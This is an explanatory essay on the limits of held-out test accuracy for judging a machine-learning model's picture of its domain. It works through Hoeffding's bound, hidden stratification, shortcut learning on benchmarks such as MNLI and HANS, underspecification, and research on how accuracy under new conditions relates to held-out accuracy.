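# Testing where a model's picture of the world is wrong, compared with held-out accuracy

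## What is a model's world model, and what does a held-out test measure?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its makers usually judge it by its held-out accuracy, which is the share of correct answers it gives on examples kept out of training. This is a good estimate of how the model will do on more cases of the same kind. It is a much weaker guide to whether the model's picture of its subject is correct, because a mistaken picture can produce correct answers across the whole range of cases the examples came from and wrong answers just outside it. To look for such mistakes, researchers write targeted evaluations, which are tests whose cases they choose to expose a suspected error instead of sampling them from the source of the training data.

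### Training and test data

For example, a model that recognises handwritten digits is trained on small greyscale images, each with a label from 0 to 9. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters) until its answers agree with the labels as often as possible. Agreement on those same images is very little evidence that the model will label new ones correctly. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the example of the nearest-neighbour method, which labels a new image by copying the label of the most similar image in its memory. When the method is tested on the images it has memorised, the most similar image is always the image itself, so it makes no errors, however badly it would do on a new one.

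The remedy is to split the data before training starts. The makers train the model on the training set and don't use the test set until the model is finished. Often they also set aside a validation set, which they use to compare several versions and pick one. Seldin insists that a set's name doesn't guarantee an unbiased score. Once someone has used a "test set" to choose between two methods, the winner's score on it is biased, and an unbiased estimate needs fresh data.

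Held-out testing grew partly out of disappointment at DARPA, the American defence research agency. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts that early AI researchers promised the agency a great deal (in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system). By the late 1980s DARPA wanted a way to measure progress, and it chose fixed tasks, public training data and scores on unseen cases. MNIST, the best-known benchmark for handwritten digits, follows that pattern. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on it, or 13 mistakes in every 10,000 images, and the field regards it as solved.

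### What the score guarantees

Held-out testing has more than custom behind it. Fix a model, draw n test cases independently from one source, and mark each answer right or wrong. The measured accuracy is the share of right answers among those n. The true accuracy is the share the model would get right over an endless supply of cases from the same source. Nobody can observe the true accuracy, but an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how far the measured one is likely to stray from it. For any margin t,

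P(|measured accuracy − true accuracy| > t) ≤ 2exp(−2nt²).

Suppose there are 10,000 test cases and the margin is two percentage points, so t = 0.02. Then 2nt² = 2 × 10,000 × 0.0004 = 8, and the chance that the score is off by more than two points is at most 2exp(−8), which is about 0.07%, or one in 1,500. With only 1,000 cases, 2nt² is 0.8 and the bound is about 90%, which is too weak to be useful.

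We can also choose a tolerable chance of error δ and solve the formula for the margin, which gives t = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). At δ = 5% and 10,000 cases, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (2021) uses a version of this to compute a lower bound on a model's accuracy.

The formula depends only on n and t, so a nearest-neighbour lookup and a network with billions of parameters get the same guarantee, whether the subject is digits or tumours. The great attraction of the method is that nobody has to understand how the model reaches its answers, but for the same reason the guarantee gives no information about that process.

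Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that are jointly sufficient for the inference from test accuracy: the test data are independent of the model, the cases are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. Choosing the best of many models weakens the independence between model and test data. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by having a large crowd shoot once each and sending whoever makes the best shot. There is a fair chance of sending a bad archer who got lucky. If the candidate models are fixed in advance, the risk of a misleading score can still be small. For 100 models tested on the same 10,000 cases, the chance that any of their scores is off by more than two points is at most 100 × 0.067%, or about 6.7%. When people design new models after seeing how the old ones scored, Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the inference is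 not always invalid, but the error bounds may become much wider.

The condition about the distribution matters most here. A distribution is a source of cases together with how often each kind of case turns up. Cases are in-distribution if they resemble the training data in how they arise, and out-of-distribution if they differ from it systematically. Hoeffding's inequality covers only cases from the distribution that supplied the test set. The textbook chapter *Generalization*, in Dive into Deep Learning, says that drawing conclusions about a different distribution requires strong assumptions about how it relates to the original one.

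Sometimes the model itself causes the change. Seldin describes a program that predicts congestion on a network link from past traffic. If operators reroute traffic according to its predictions, the predictions stop being true. He also points out that boxers rarely wear glasses, so boxing reliably predicts reasonable eyesight. If a model learned this correlation, its good held-out score would be valid, but the model would not help anyone hoping to improve their vision by taking boxing classes, because people who sign up for that reason are a different population from the one in the data.

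*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) goes further and argues that, for generative AI, the assumption of a shared distribution is "broken beyond repair". According to the paper, the space of possible prompts is so vast that checking whether two sets of prompts come from the same distribution is close to meaningless, and evaluators should deliberately pick cases unlike anything the model has seen. The advice seems right, but the theorem still applies. An evaluator can draw cases at random from any distribution they specify, including one absent from the training data, and the bound will hold for accuracy on *that* distribution. However, no theorem links the test distribution to the distribution of prompts that users will send.

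### States and world models

A state is the set of facts about a situation that determine what can happen next. In chess, it is the position on the board plus a few facts the board doesn't show, such as whose turn it is and whether a king has moved and so lost the right to castle. For someone following street directions, it is roughly the intersection where they are standing.

A model's world model is what it appears to believe, judging by its behavior, about the states of a domain and how they change. This definition applies whether or not the model really believes anything. For example, a model that recommends a left turn at a corner with no street on the left is behaving as if there were a street there. An evaluator can check this against a reference model, which is whatever rules, simulator, law or measurements the evaluator takes as the truth about the domain.

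Not everyone uses the term this way. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish what a model's behaviour implies from what its internals represent. Researchers study the internals with tools such as the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact (the position on a board, say) from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model's answers may not depend on it.

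A model's internal representations can appear to track the world even when its outputs imply a wrong picture of it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks' internal representations appeared to encode the ride's current location, and nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' outputs bore little resemblance to Manhattan. Their tests use only the sequences a model produces, and check, among other things, whether it treats two routes to the same place alike. Users are affected by a model's behaviour, so from here on "world model" without a qualifier means the behavioural kind.

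Both of these differ from a system built to predict an environment, which engineers also call a world model. Such a system takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) traces this usage to David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2018 proposed learning a simulator in which an agent could plan. Later examples include Dreamer, which learned to act entirely inside its own simulated experience, and Genie, a series of systems that generate interactive video environments. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that make such predictions in text, for instance by predicting the next webpage from the current one and a click. An ordinary chatbot has no such component, though its answers still imply something about how webpages behave.

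The term "implicit world model" can be confusing. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) contrasts "explicit" world models, which simulate, with "implicit" ones, which store knowledge in learned representations. Vafa and colleagues also use the term "implicit world model", but they measure it from outputs alone.

A purpose-built simulator can also be wrong about its environment, and a high score on single-step predictions can mislead because errors accumulate over many steps. Li and colleagues report an experiment in which text simulators predicted the next state correctly about 99% of the time in structured environments. An agent that plans 100 steps ahead needs 100 correct predictions in a row. If each prediction had an independent 99% chance of being correct, all 100 would be correct about 37% of the time.

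### Where a good rule stops working

Models can handle new cases because they learn regularities. A learned abstraction is a regularity, such as a rule, concept or category, that a model applies across many cases. Misapplication means applying a learned abstraction to cases where it no longer holds.

For example, the rule that water boils at 100 °C is accurate near sea level but about 10 °C too high at 3,000 metres. Water boils when its vapour pressure reaches the pressure of the surrounding air. Air pressure falls with height, so the boiling point does too. *High Elevation Food Preparation* (Colorado State University Extension, 2023) gives air pressure as 14.7 pounds per square inch at sea level and 10.2 at 10,000 feet. It lists the boiling point as 203 °F (95 °C) at 5,000 feet (about 1,500 metres) and 193 °F (about 89 °C) at 10,000 feet (3,048 metres).

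Suppose a model has learned this rule from thermometer readings in kitchens below 150 metres. According to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), the boiling point drops by just under 1 °F for every 500 feet, so altitude shifts it by only about half a degree Celsius across these kitchens. If answers within two degrees count as correct, the model should score close to 100% on 10,000 held-out readings from the same kitchens. Hoeffding's inequality applies in full to that score, yet the model gets every case wrong at 3,000 metres. Even if one kitchen in every thousand in the data set were in the mountains, the score would drop only to about 99.9%, which would barely reveal the problem.

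No amount of extra data from the same kitchens would fix this, because the model lacks a variable, air pressure, that hardly changed in its training data. A second model that had learned how boiling point depends on pressure would get practically the same held-out score and also be right on the mountain. When one training procedure can produce either model, this is called underspecification. The error is also systematic, in that anyone who knows the physics could predict its direction and size, which makes it possible to design a test for it.

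Ten degrees can affect food safety. Colorado State University Extension warns that slow cookers simmer at a lower temperature at high elevations, which makes it harder for food to reach a safe temperature and for the heat to destroy bacteria. A cooking assistant trained only on sea-level cooking would give unsafe advice there, and the advice would read just like its good advice. Developers sample the conditions they have access to, but customers may use the system in other conditions. The models that Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi rides usually found the shortest route between two intersections, but their performance broke down when the researchers introduced detours, which real drivers eventually encounter. Zhu notes that ordinary language-model pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions. This matters most for systems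 that act, because their actions can lead to situations that nobody sampled.

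## Why can a model score almost perfectly and still have the world wrong?

The model in the kitchen example failed in places its data never covered, but a test can also miss serious mistakes in situations it does cover. Rare failures hardly affect an average. Situations that differ in important ways often call for the same next step, so a model can get the step right without telling them apart. And a test set comes from the same source as the training set, so it usually contains the same accidental clues.

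### Rare cases barely count

Overall accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on each kind of case, weighted by that kind's share of the data. Suppose one kind makes up 1 in every 10,000 cases, and the model gets all of those wrong and everything else right. Its true accuracy is 99.99%, just 0.01 percentage points below perfect. The margin of error for a test of 10,000 cases was about 1.4 points, more than a hundred times as large as that difference.

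The test often won't contain the rare kind at all. Each independent draw misses it with probability 0.9999, so all 10,000 draws miss it with probability 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. When that happens, the model gets a perfect score. Evaluators would need about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of including even one of the rare kind, and they could easily dismiss one wrong answer in 30,000 as a labelling mistake. But a service that answers a million questions a day from the same source would get the rare kind about 100 times a day.

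Medical researchers call this problem hidden stratification. According to *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022), systems that are very accurate on average often do much worse on certain subsets of images, and the gap can exceed 20%. Suppose a model is right on 75% of slides showing a tumour type that makes up 2% of the data, and on 95% of all other slides. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 75% = 94.6%, barely below 95%. Scoring each important subset separately would show the gap, but someone has to identify the subsets first, which the paper describes as a major challenge that requires extensive knowledge of how people will use the system.

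How often a case occurs is also a poor guide to how much harm an error on it would do. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, give the example of aggressive lung cancers that are less common than other types. A learning algorithm may raise its overall accuracy by concentrating its errors on those cancers.

Ordinary training also weights errors by frequency, because it minimises the average error over the training examples. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) constructs a family of data sets in which a simple linear model trained for average performance approaches 0% accuracy on its worst subclass as the share of the rare subclasses shrinks towards zero. The same kind of model approaches 100% when it is trained to do well on whichever subclass is currently worst. So a model is most likely to be wrong on rare cases, where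 a held-out test is least likely to reveal the error.

### Different states often allow the same next step

Checking whether a language model's next move is legal can be a misleading test of how well it understands a game. The test is a natural one because language models produce text one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol). Vafa and colleagues, who trained the taxi-route models described earlier, explain the problem using an invented game called cumulative Connect-4.

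The game uses an upright grid with 7 columns and n rows. Two players take turns dropping a disc into any column that still has room. Unlike in ordinary Connect-4, four in a row doesn't end the game. Play continues until the board is full, so the record of a game is a string of 7n digits from 1 to 7. The state is just the number of discs in each column, because that determines which moves are legal.

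A "model" that ignores all previous moves and picks one of the 7 columns uniformly at random has no information about the board, but any move it makes is legal as long as no column is full. With 1,000 rows, each column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so there are 1,001⁷ possible boards, of which 1,000⁷ have no full column. The model is therefore certain to make a legal move on (1000/1001)⁷ of all boards, or about 99.3%. With the six rows of an ordinary set, the figure would be (6/7)⁷, or about 34%, so the near-perfect score comes entirely from the height of the board.

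A held-out test samples positions from actual games rather than equally from all possible boards, but this makes little difference. If the players choose at random among the open columns, the first column fills up after roughly 6,700 of the 7,000 moves, so the model cannot make a mistake during about the first 96% of a typical game.

Vafa and colleagues also prove that, in a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, a model recovers the world if and only if it has exact next-token prediction. A model recovers the world if, after any legal history, the sequences it can generate are exactly the legal ones. It has exact next-token prediction if, after any legal history, it gives a positive probability to every legal next token and to no others. This result seems to conflict with the claim that a model can score almost perfectly and still have the world wrong.

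The proof is short. If the model generates exactly the legal sequences, it must also get single tokens right, because a single token is a sequence of length one. In the other direction, a sequence is legal only if every step in it is legal, since no later move can repair an illegal one. A model that is right about each step after each history will therefore allow every legal sequence, and will rule out every illegal sequence at its first illegal step. (Real models give at least a tiny probability to everything, so in practice the researchers count a token as allowed if its probability exceeds a small threshold, such as 1%.)

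So perfect prediction of the next step would be enough, but 99.3% is not close to enough. The proof needs the model to be right after *every* history, and the random model can go wrong only on boards with a full column. Those are the only boards where choosing a legal move requires any knowledge of the state. On all the others, a model that had counted every disc would score the same as one that had counted none. The random model's score is close to 100% because few of the boards in the test have a full column.

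Over a whole game, the random model would almost certainly make an illegal move. To fill the board without one, it would have to pick each column exactly 1,000 times in 7,000 tries. The chance of this is about 1 in 94 billion.

Looking a few moves further ahead doesn't necessarily help. With 1,000 rows, any two boards with fewer than 100 discs in every column allow the same moves for the next 900 turns, however different they are. Vafa and colleagues draw a pair of boards on a smaller grid. The shortest sequence that is legal on one and illegal on the other has four moves, but along some other sequences the difference doesn't show until the 30th move, so an evaluator who tried a few short continuations at random could easily miss it. In their own tests, Vafa and colleagues look specifically for the continuations that separate two states.

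Training a model to predict one step at a time can leave the same gap. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial worlds of 1,024 states whose actions obey a rule, such as "left" always undoing "right". They trained networks on 95% of the transitions and held out 5% that could be deduced from the rest using the rule. For instance, if "left" leads from state 2 to state 1, "right" must lead from state 1 to state 2.

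Networks that learned to predict each next state fitted the transitions they were given but did no better than chance on the ones the researchers withheld, except in a trivial world where the two actions were identical. A conventional held-out test would consist of new paths through the familiar transitions, and these networks would pass it. When Detkov and Thomson hid the intermediate states, so that a network had to work out the combined effect of two actions, average accuracy on the withheld transitions rose to 96% for three of the rules. It stayed at chance for a fourth rule, under which repeating an action a set number of times brings you back to where you started.

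### The test set contains the same shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what makes that answer right. If the people or programs that produced the training data left a shortcut in it, they normally left it in the test data too, so a model that relies on the shortcut can still score well.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied this in natural language inference, where a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by understanding the passive, or by assuming that a sentence implies any sentence made from its words. With the second method, it would also wrongly conclude that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies "The actor paid the judge".

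Models of the time learned the task from MNLI, a collection of 392,702 training pairs written by crowd workers. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in which the word-overlap assumption gave the right answer and only 261 in which it gave the wrong one. A model that relied on the assumption and got all 261 wrong would lose less than 0.07 percentage points of training accuracy. Even those 261 pairs were weak evidence against the assumption, because in 133 of them the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, and a model could learn to treat that as an exception.

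McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS to find out what the models had learned. It targets word overlap and two narrower assumptions: that a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words, and that it implies any complete clause inside it. For each assumption, they wrote five sentence templates where it works and five where it fails, then generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 30,000 in all. They kept the vocabulary simple and used only verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in the relevant constructions, so that unfamiliar words could not explain a failure.

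BERT, then one of the best language models, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, it scored between 95% and 99% on examples where the assumptions hold. On examples where they fail, it scored 16% for word overlap, 4% for runs of words and 16% for clauses, while random guessing would have scored 50%. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MNLI, but their accuracy was about the same whether the assumptions held (75%) or failed (77%), so their mistakes had some other cause.

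McCoy and colleagues then retrained BERT with 30,000 examples like those in HANS added to the training data. Its accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100% in every category, while its accuracy on MNLI went from 84.1% to 84.4%. MNLI scores therefore barely differed between a model that nearly always relied on the shortcuts and one that almost never did. It is less clear how far the retrained model had learned the general rule, since the new examples used the same templates as HANS. When the researchers withheld some of the templates from training, BERT did well on a few of them and scored 0% on others.

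Language models have improved a lot since 2019, but the shortcuts in MNLI are still there. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports that a simple word-counting program given only the second sentence of each pair gets 54.3% right, where guessing would get a third. Words such as "not" and "never" help it, because crowd workers often used them when writing a contradiction. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also deleted all the nouns from the pairs and gave what was left to eight large language models. The seven that answered directly kept between 36% and 70% of their above-chance accuracy. On ANLI, a similar benchmark whose writers were trying to fool strong models, they kept only 14% to 29%.

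To check whether the models had simply memorised MNLI, which has been online for years, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items, most of them with first sentences from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some of the second sentences were written to MNLI's original instructions, and others were written to avoid its known cues. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on the others. When they instead removed everything except nouns and verbs, including words like "not", all seven models they tested this way kept less of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items. The shortcut thus appeared in new items too, because it came from the way people write them. Only one volunteer checked the label on most of the new items, so the exact percentages are rough, but the direction was the same for every model.

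The eight models scored 93% to 98% on the intact items without cues, so they can evidently draw the inference when no shortcut is available. MNLI is a poor test of this ability, because a model that scores well on it may have drawn the inference or used a shortcut.

### Reading X-rays without the X-rays

In a starker example, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Mirage*, 2026) trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, the largest set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test, it beat every leading image-reading model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test.

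This result is sound by the standard in the previous section, because the test questions were new to the model and came from the same source as the training questions. Yet the model would give the same answer to a question whichever patient's X-ray accompanied it.

Asadi and colleagues deliberately built a model to guess, but models that can process images also do well without them. When the researchers left out the visual input, four leading models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy across six image and video benchmarks. As Asadi and colleagues note, this doesn't prove that the models ignore images when they have them. A correct answer without an image also isn't necessarily a shortcut. Many medical questions describe the patient's symptoms and history, which are legitimate evidence, and a good doctor could often name the most likely disease from them.

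Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, addressed this objection by selecting 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. The text typically contained little more than a request for the diagnosis. GPT-5 got 66.3% of them right with the image and 37.7% without it. Random guessing among five options would get 20%. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the image, mostly because it declined to answer, which is surely the better response.

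The extra 18 points must have come from the original wrong options, which helped GPT-5 guess. When Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%, which is chance. If it had remembered the right answers, it should have kept its score. With the image, the same change made the questions much easier, and GPT-5's score rose from 66.3% to 90.9%.

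Some of the clues are familiar to experienced exam-takers. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined six sets of medical image questions and found 306 where the right option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. Making the options similar in length and detail, without changing the medical content, lowered the models' accuracy by 6.6 points. Across all six sets, a panel of openly available models averaged 62.6% when given the image, question and options, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the options.

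Outside medicine, *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) measures how much of a benchmark a model can learn from its wording by training a language model on the text of part of the test set, without images, and scoring it on the rest. On two benchmarks whose questions come from templates, this training raised the model's accuracy by 17.9 and 13.1 points. The model learned little on MMMU, which draws more on general knowledge, even though GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. A high score without the image can therefore come from what a model already knows as well as from patterns in the benchmark's wording.

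Gu and colleagues also tried changing the picture instead of removing it. For 40 questions, they substituted an image that made one of the wrong options correct and left the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, so it still chose the new correct answer about half the time. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

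## How well does held-out accuracy predict performance under new conditions?

Held-out accuracy often predicts very well how a model will do on data from a new source, even though Hoeffding's inequality gives no bound for such data. If one image classifier is more accurate than another on photos like those in its training set, it is usually also more accurate on photos from a new source. This pattern is the best argument for relying on held-out tests, but it has some serious exceptions.

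### Accuracy on the line

For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour lookups to large neural networks. They tested each model on held-out cases and on cases from a different distribution, then plotted its two accuracies as a single point.

Accuracy can't keep rising in a straight line because it can't exceed 100%, so the researchers rescaled both axes with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2, so a rise from 84% to 97.7% covers about the same distance on the axis as a rise from 50% to 84%. They then fitted a straight line and calculated R², the share of the variation in transformed new-condition accuracy that the line accounts for.

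| Training data | New test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a test set rebuilt to the original recipe | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another photo collection | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test photos with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet (a much larger photo collection) | ImageNet-V2, a rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 219 |
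| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Computer-rendered objects | The same task with altered lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Wildlife photos from automatic cameras | Photos from other cameras, for pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| The same wildlife photos | Photos from other cameras, for models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

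Most of these correlations are very strong. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data almost always moved it along the line. But the line usually runs below the diagonal, so models lose accuracy in the new conditions even when the drop is predictable. People do about equally well on CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt versions, which suggests that the new photos are not much harder in themselves.

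### Why there might be a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model. Each case consists of d measurements and belongs to one of two equally common classes. The class averages are μ and −μ, and the measurements scatter around them with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has accuracy Φ(m), where

m = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

This is the distance from a class average to the classifier's boundary, in standard deviations. The probit transform undoes Φ and leaves m itself.

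Now suppose that new conditions multiply the class averages by α and the scatter by γ, and also move the averages a distance β in a random direction Δ. Substituting these into the formula gives

m′ = (α/γ)m + (β/γσ)(θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second depends on how closely the random direction aligns with the classifier's weights, which is typically about 1/√d in d dimensions. With 100,000 measurements, this overlap is about 0.003, so every linear classifier falls almost exactly on the line. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 95% held-out accuracy gets about 87.5% in the new conditions, and one with 99% gets about 95%.

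The argument holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the model has learned. Miller and colleagues note that the relationship can break down if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. A targeted evaluation is closer to this case than to a random shift, so a strong trend on rebuilt test sets is weak evidence of how models will do on a targeted evaluation.

The model also requires the data's scatter to keep the same shape under the new conditions. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of random noise to the CIFAR-10 test photos and comparing accuracy on the original and noisy versions. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photos, the R² between the two accuracies was 0.93. When the noise was independent from pixel to pixel, R² fell to 0.44.

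The most worrying exception was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which a model must detect breast cancer that has spread. The new test images came from a hospital that supplied no training data, and hospitals differ in how they stain and scan tissue. Among models with 95% held-out accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Training on randomly altered copies of the images reduced it a lot but did not eliminate it.

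### Same score, different model

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains how models with equal held-out scores can perform differently under new conditions. Its simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data can be used to estimate this difference but not β or D separately.

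For example, β = 0.25 with D = 20 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they predict held-out days from the same early weeks equally well. But if the epidemic runs its course, the first pair implies that about 48% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies about 4.5%. Training does not favor either pair, so the forecast can depend on an arbitrary choice such as the starting guess for D.

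The researchers looked for the same problem in neural networks. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. Held-out accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 models should be about half a point apart on the ordinary photos and about 11 points apart on the pixelated ones. Held-out accuracy did not reliably predict which models would do best on the pixelated photos.

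Accuracy varied less between models under some other changes, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points when the researchers altered the brightness and 0.2 points on ObjectNet, a set of photos showing everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. But models with similar accuracy still often disagreed on individual photos. Two of them gave different answers on about 51% of ObjectNet photos, compared with about 25% of ImageNet photos from the same classes. Many of the ObjectNet disagreements must have been between two wrong answers, since the models got only 26% of those photos right.

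The team also trained 100 versions of BERT, the language model from the HANS experiments, to work out which person a pronoun refers to. They used five seeds for the initial training and, for each of those, 20 seeds for the task-specific training. All 100 versions scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then tested the models on sentences whose wording settles the answer, and measured the correlation between each model's preferences and the actual share of women in the occupation mentioned. This correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relationship with accuracy (the rank correlation was 0.08). Another 100 versions trained on MNLI scored between 83.4% and 84.4%, and the rank correlation between their MNLI and HANS scores was 0.07.

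A model can rely on a stereotype or shortcut that doesn't improve its held-out accuracy. In the journal version (2022), D'Amour and colleagues say that underspecification is common where developers validate models mainly on held-out data from the training distribution. They also warn against treating one model's failure on a targeted test as a fact about its architecture, because the same architecture trained with another random seed might pass.

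### How both findings can be true

These results are compatible with an R² of 0.99, because R² depends on how varied the models are. Suppose that, across a wide range of models, the accuracies predicted by the line have a standard deviation of 15 points, and actual accuracies scatter around the predictions with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Ignoring the probit transform, the line accounts for 15²/(15² + 1.5²), or 99%, of the variation.

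If we keep only models with nearly the same held-out score, the predictions might vary by just 0.5 points. The scatter would be as large as before, but the line would account for only 0.5²/(0.5² + 1.5²), or 10%, of the variation. Miller and colleagues compared models of very different quality, whereas D'Amour and colleagues deliberately compared models with nearly equal held-out scores. Developers often have to compare similar models too, because they have usually discarded the bad ones by the time they choose which to release.

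This arithmetic cannot explain away Camelyon17, where the scatter itself was enormous. Nor does it cover cases where the line slopes the wrong way.

### When better scores go with worse performance

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* how higher held-out accuracy can go with lower accuracy under new conditions. They consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a class by whether the total is positive or negative. Only a few features are related to the correct label, and the rest are called nuisance features. New conditions change only the nuisance features, so a model that ignored them would be as accurate as before.

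The problem starts when the model fits incorrect training labels. Because the signal features point to the correct labels, the model can fit the incorrect ones only by using chance patterns in the nuisance features. This may do little harm on new cases from the original distribution, where the nuisance features raise the total about as often as they lower it. If conditions change so that many of them shift the total in the same direction, the small errors add up.

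Suppose the model gives weight to k nuisance features, with each weight between τ and M in size. Let γ be the average amount by which the shift lowers the total per unit of nuisance weight, so that the whole push is at least kτγ. Let C be the largest positive total the model gives to any case before the shift. If kτγ is greater than C, the push is on average enough to turn even that total negative. The individual features also shift randomly and independently around their averages, and σ limits the size of those fluctuations. The theorem says that, for any case with a positive total,

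P(the total stops being positive) ≥ 1 − exp(−(kτγ − C)² / (2kσ²M²)).

For example, suppose every nuisance weight is 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2. If the model uses 50 nuisance features, the push is 2.5 and at least 22% of the positive answers flip. With 100 features, the push is 5 and at least 98.9% flip. Any case the model correctly placed in the positive class can flip, however reliable those answers were on the held-out test.

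The theorem is about a single classifier. For held-out accuracy and accuracy under the shift to be negatively correlated across models, the models with better held-out scores must also rely more on nuisance features. Sanyal and colleagues found this in a simulation with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels. More training data raised held-out accuracy, but it also gave the models more wrong labels to memorise, so the nuisance weights grew in number and size and accuracy under the shift fell. When all the labels were correct, both accuracies rose together.

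The correlation also depended on the direction of the shift. It was negative when the shift pointed within 45 degrees of the most damaging direction, and turned positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. This fits the earlier theorem, because a random direction in a space with very many dimensions is almost always nearly perpendicular to a model's weights. Sanyal and colleagues argue that an exactly perpendicular shift is very unlikely in practice and that a slight alignment is enough for their theorem. That seems right for the theorem, but in their simulation a slight alignment did not make the correlation negative.

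The researchers also trained more than 400 neural networks on satellite images, after building in a correlation between region and label and adding label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted the noisy training set perfectly, those with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse on the new images. The trend was positive without the noise, and positive but weaker among networks that had not fitted all the noisy labels, for instance because their training was stopped early. Few real data sets are this noisy, so the experiment shows that a reversal can happen, but not how common it is. Still, perfect accuracy on training data known to contain mistakes should make developers suspicious.

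### What an average can hide

A positive trend on a whole test set can also hide large groups of cases where the trend is negative. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a different hospital system. Across all these images, the correlation between held-out and new accuracy was 0.86. The researchers then searched for a subset on which models with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse, and found one of 55,000 images, more than three-quarters of the total, with a correlation of −0.60.

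Because anyone who searches for a negative correlation might find one, the researchers chose the images using some of the models and calculated the correlation on others. The negative correlation held, though less strongly, when the two groups of models had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive trend. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the chosen subset was not simply a collection of hard or mislabelled cases. Such subsets varied a lot in size. In PACS, where models trained on photos, paintings and cartoons must recognise sketches, the largest made up only 6% of the images.

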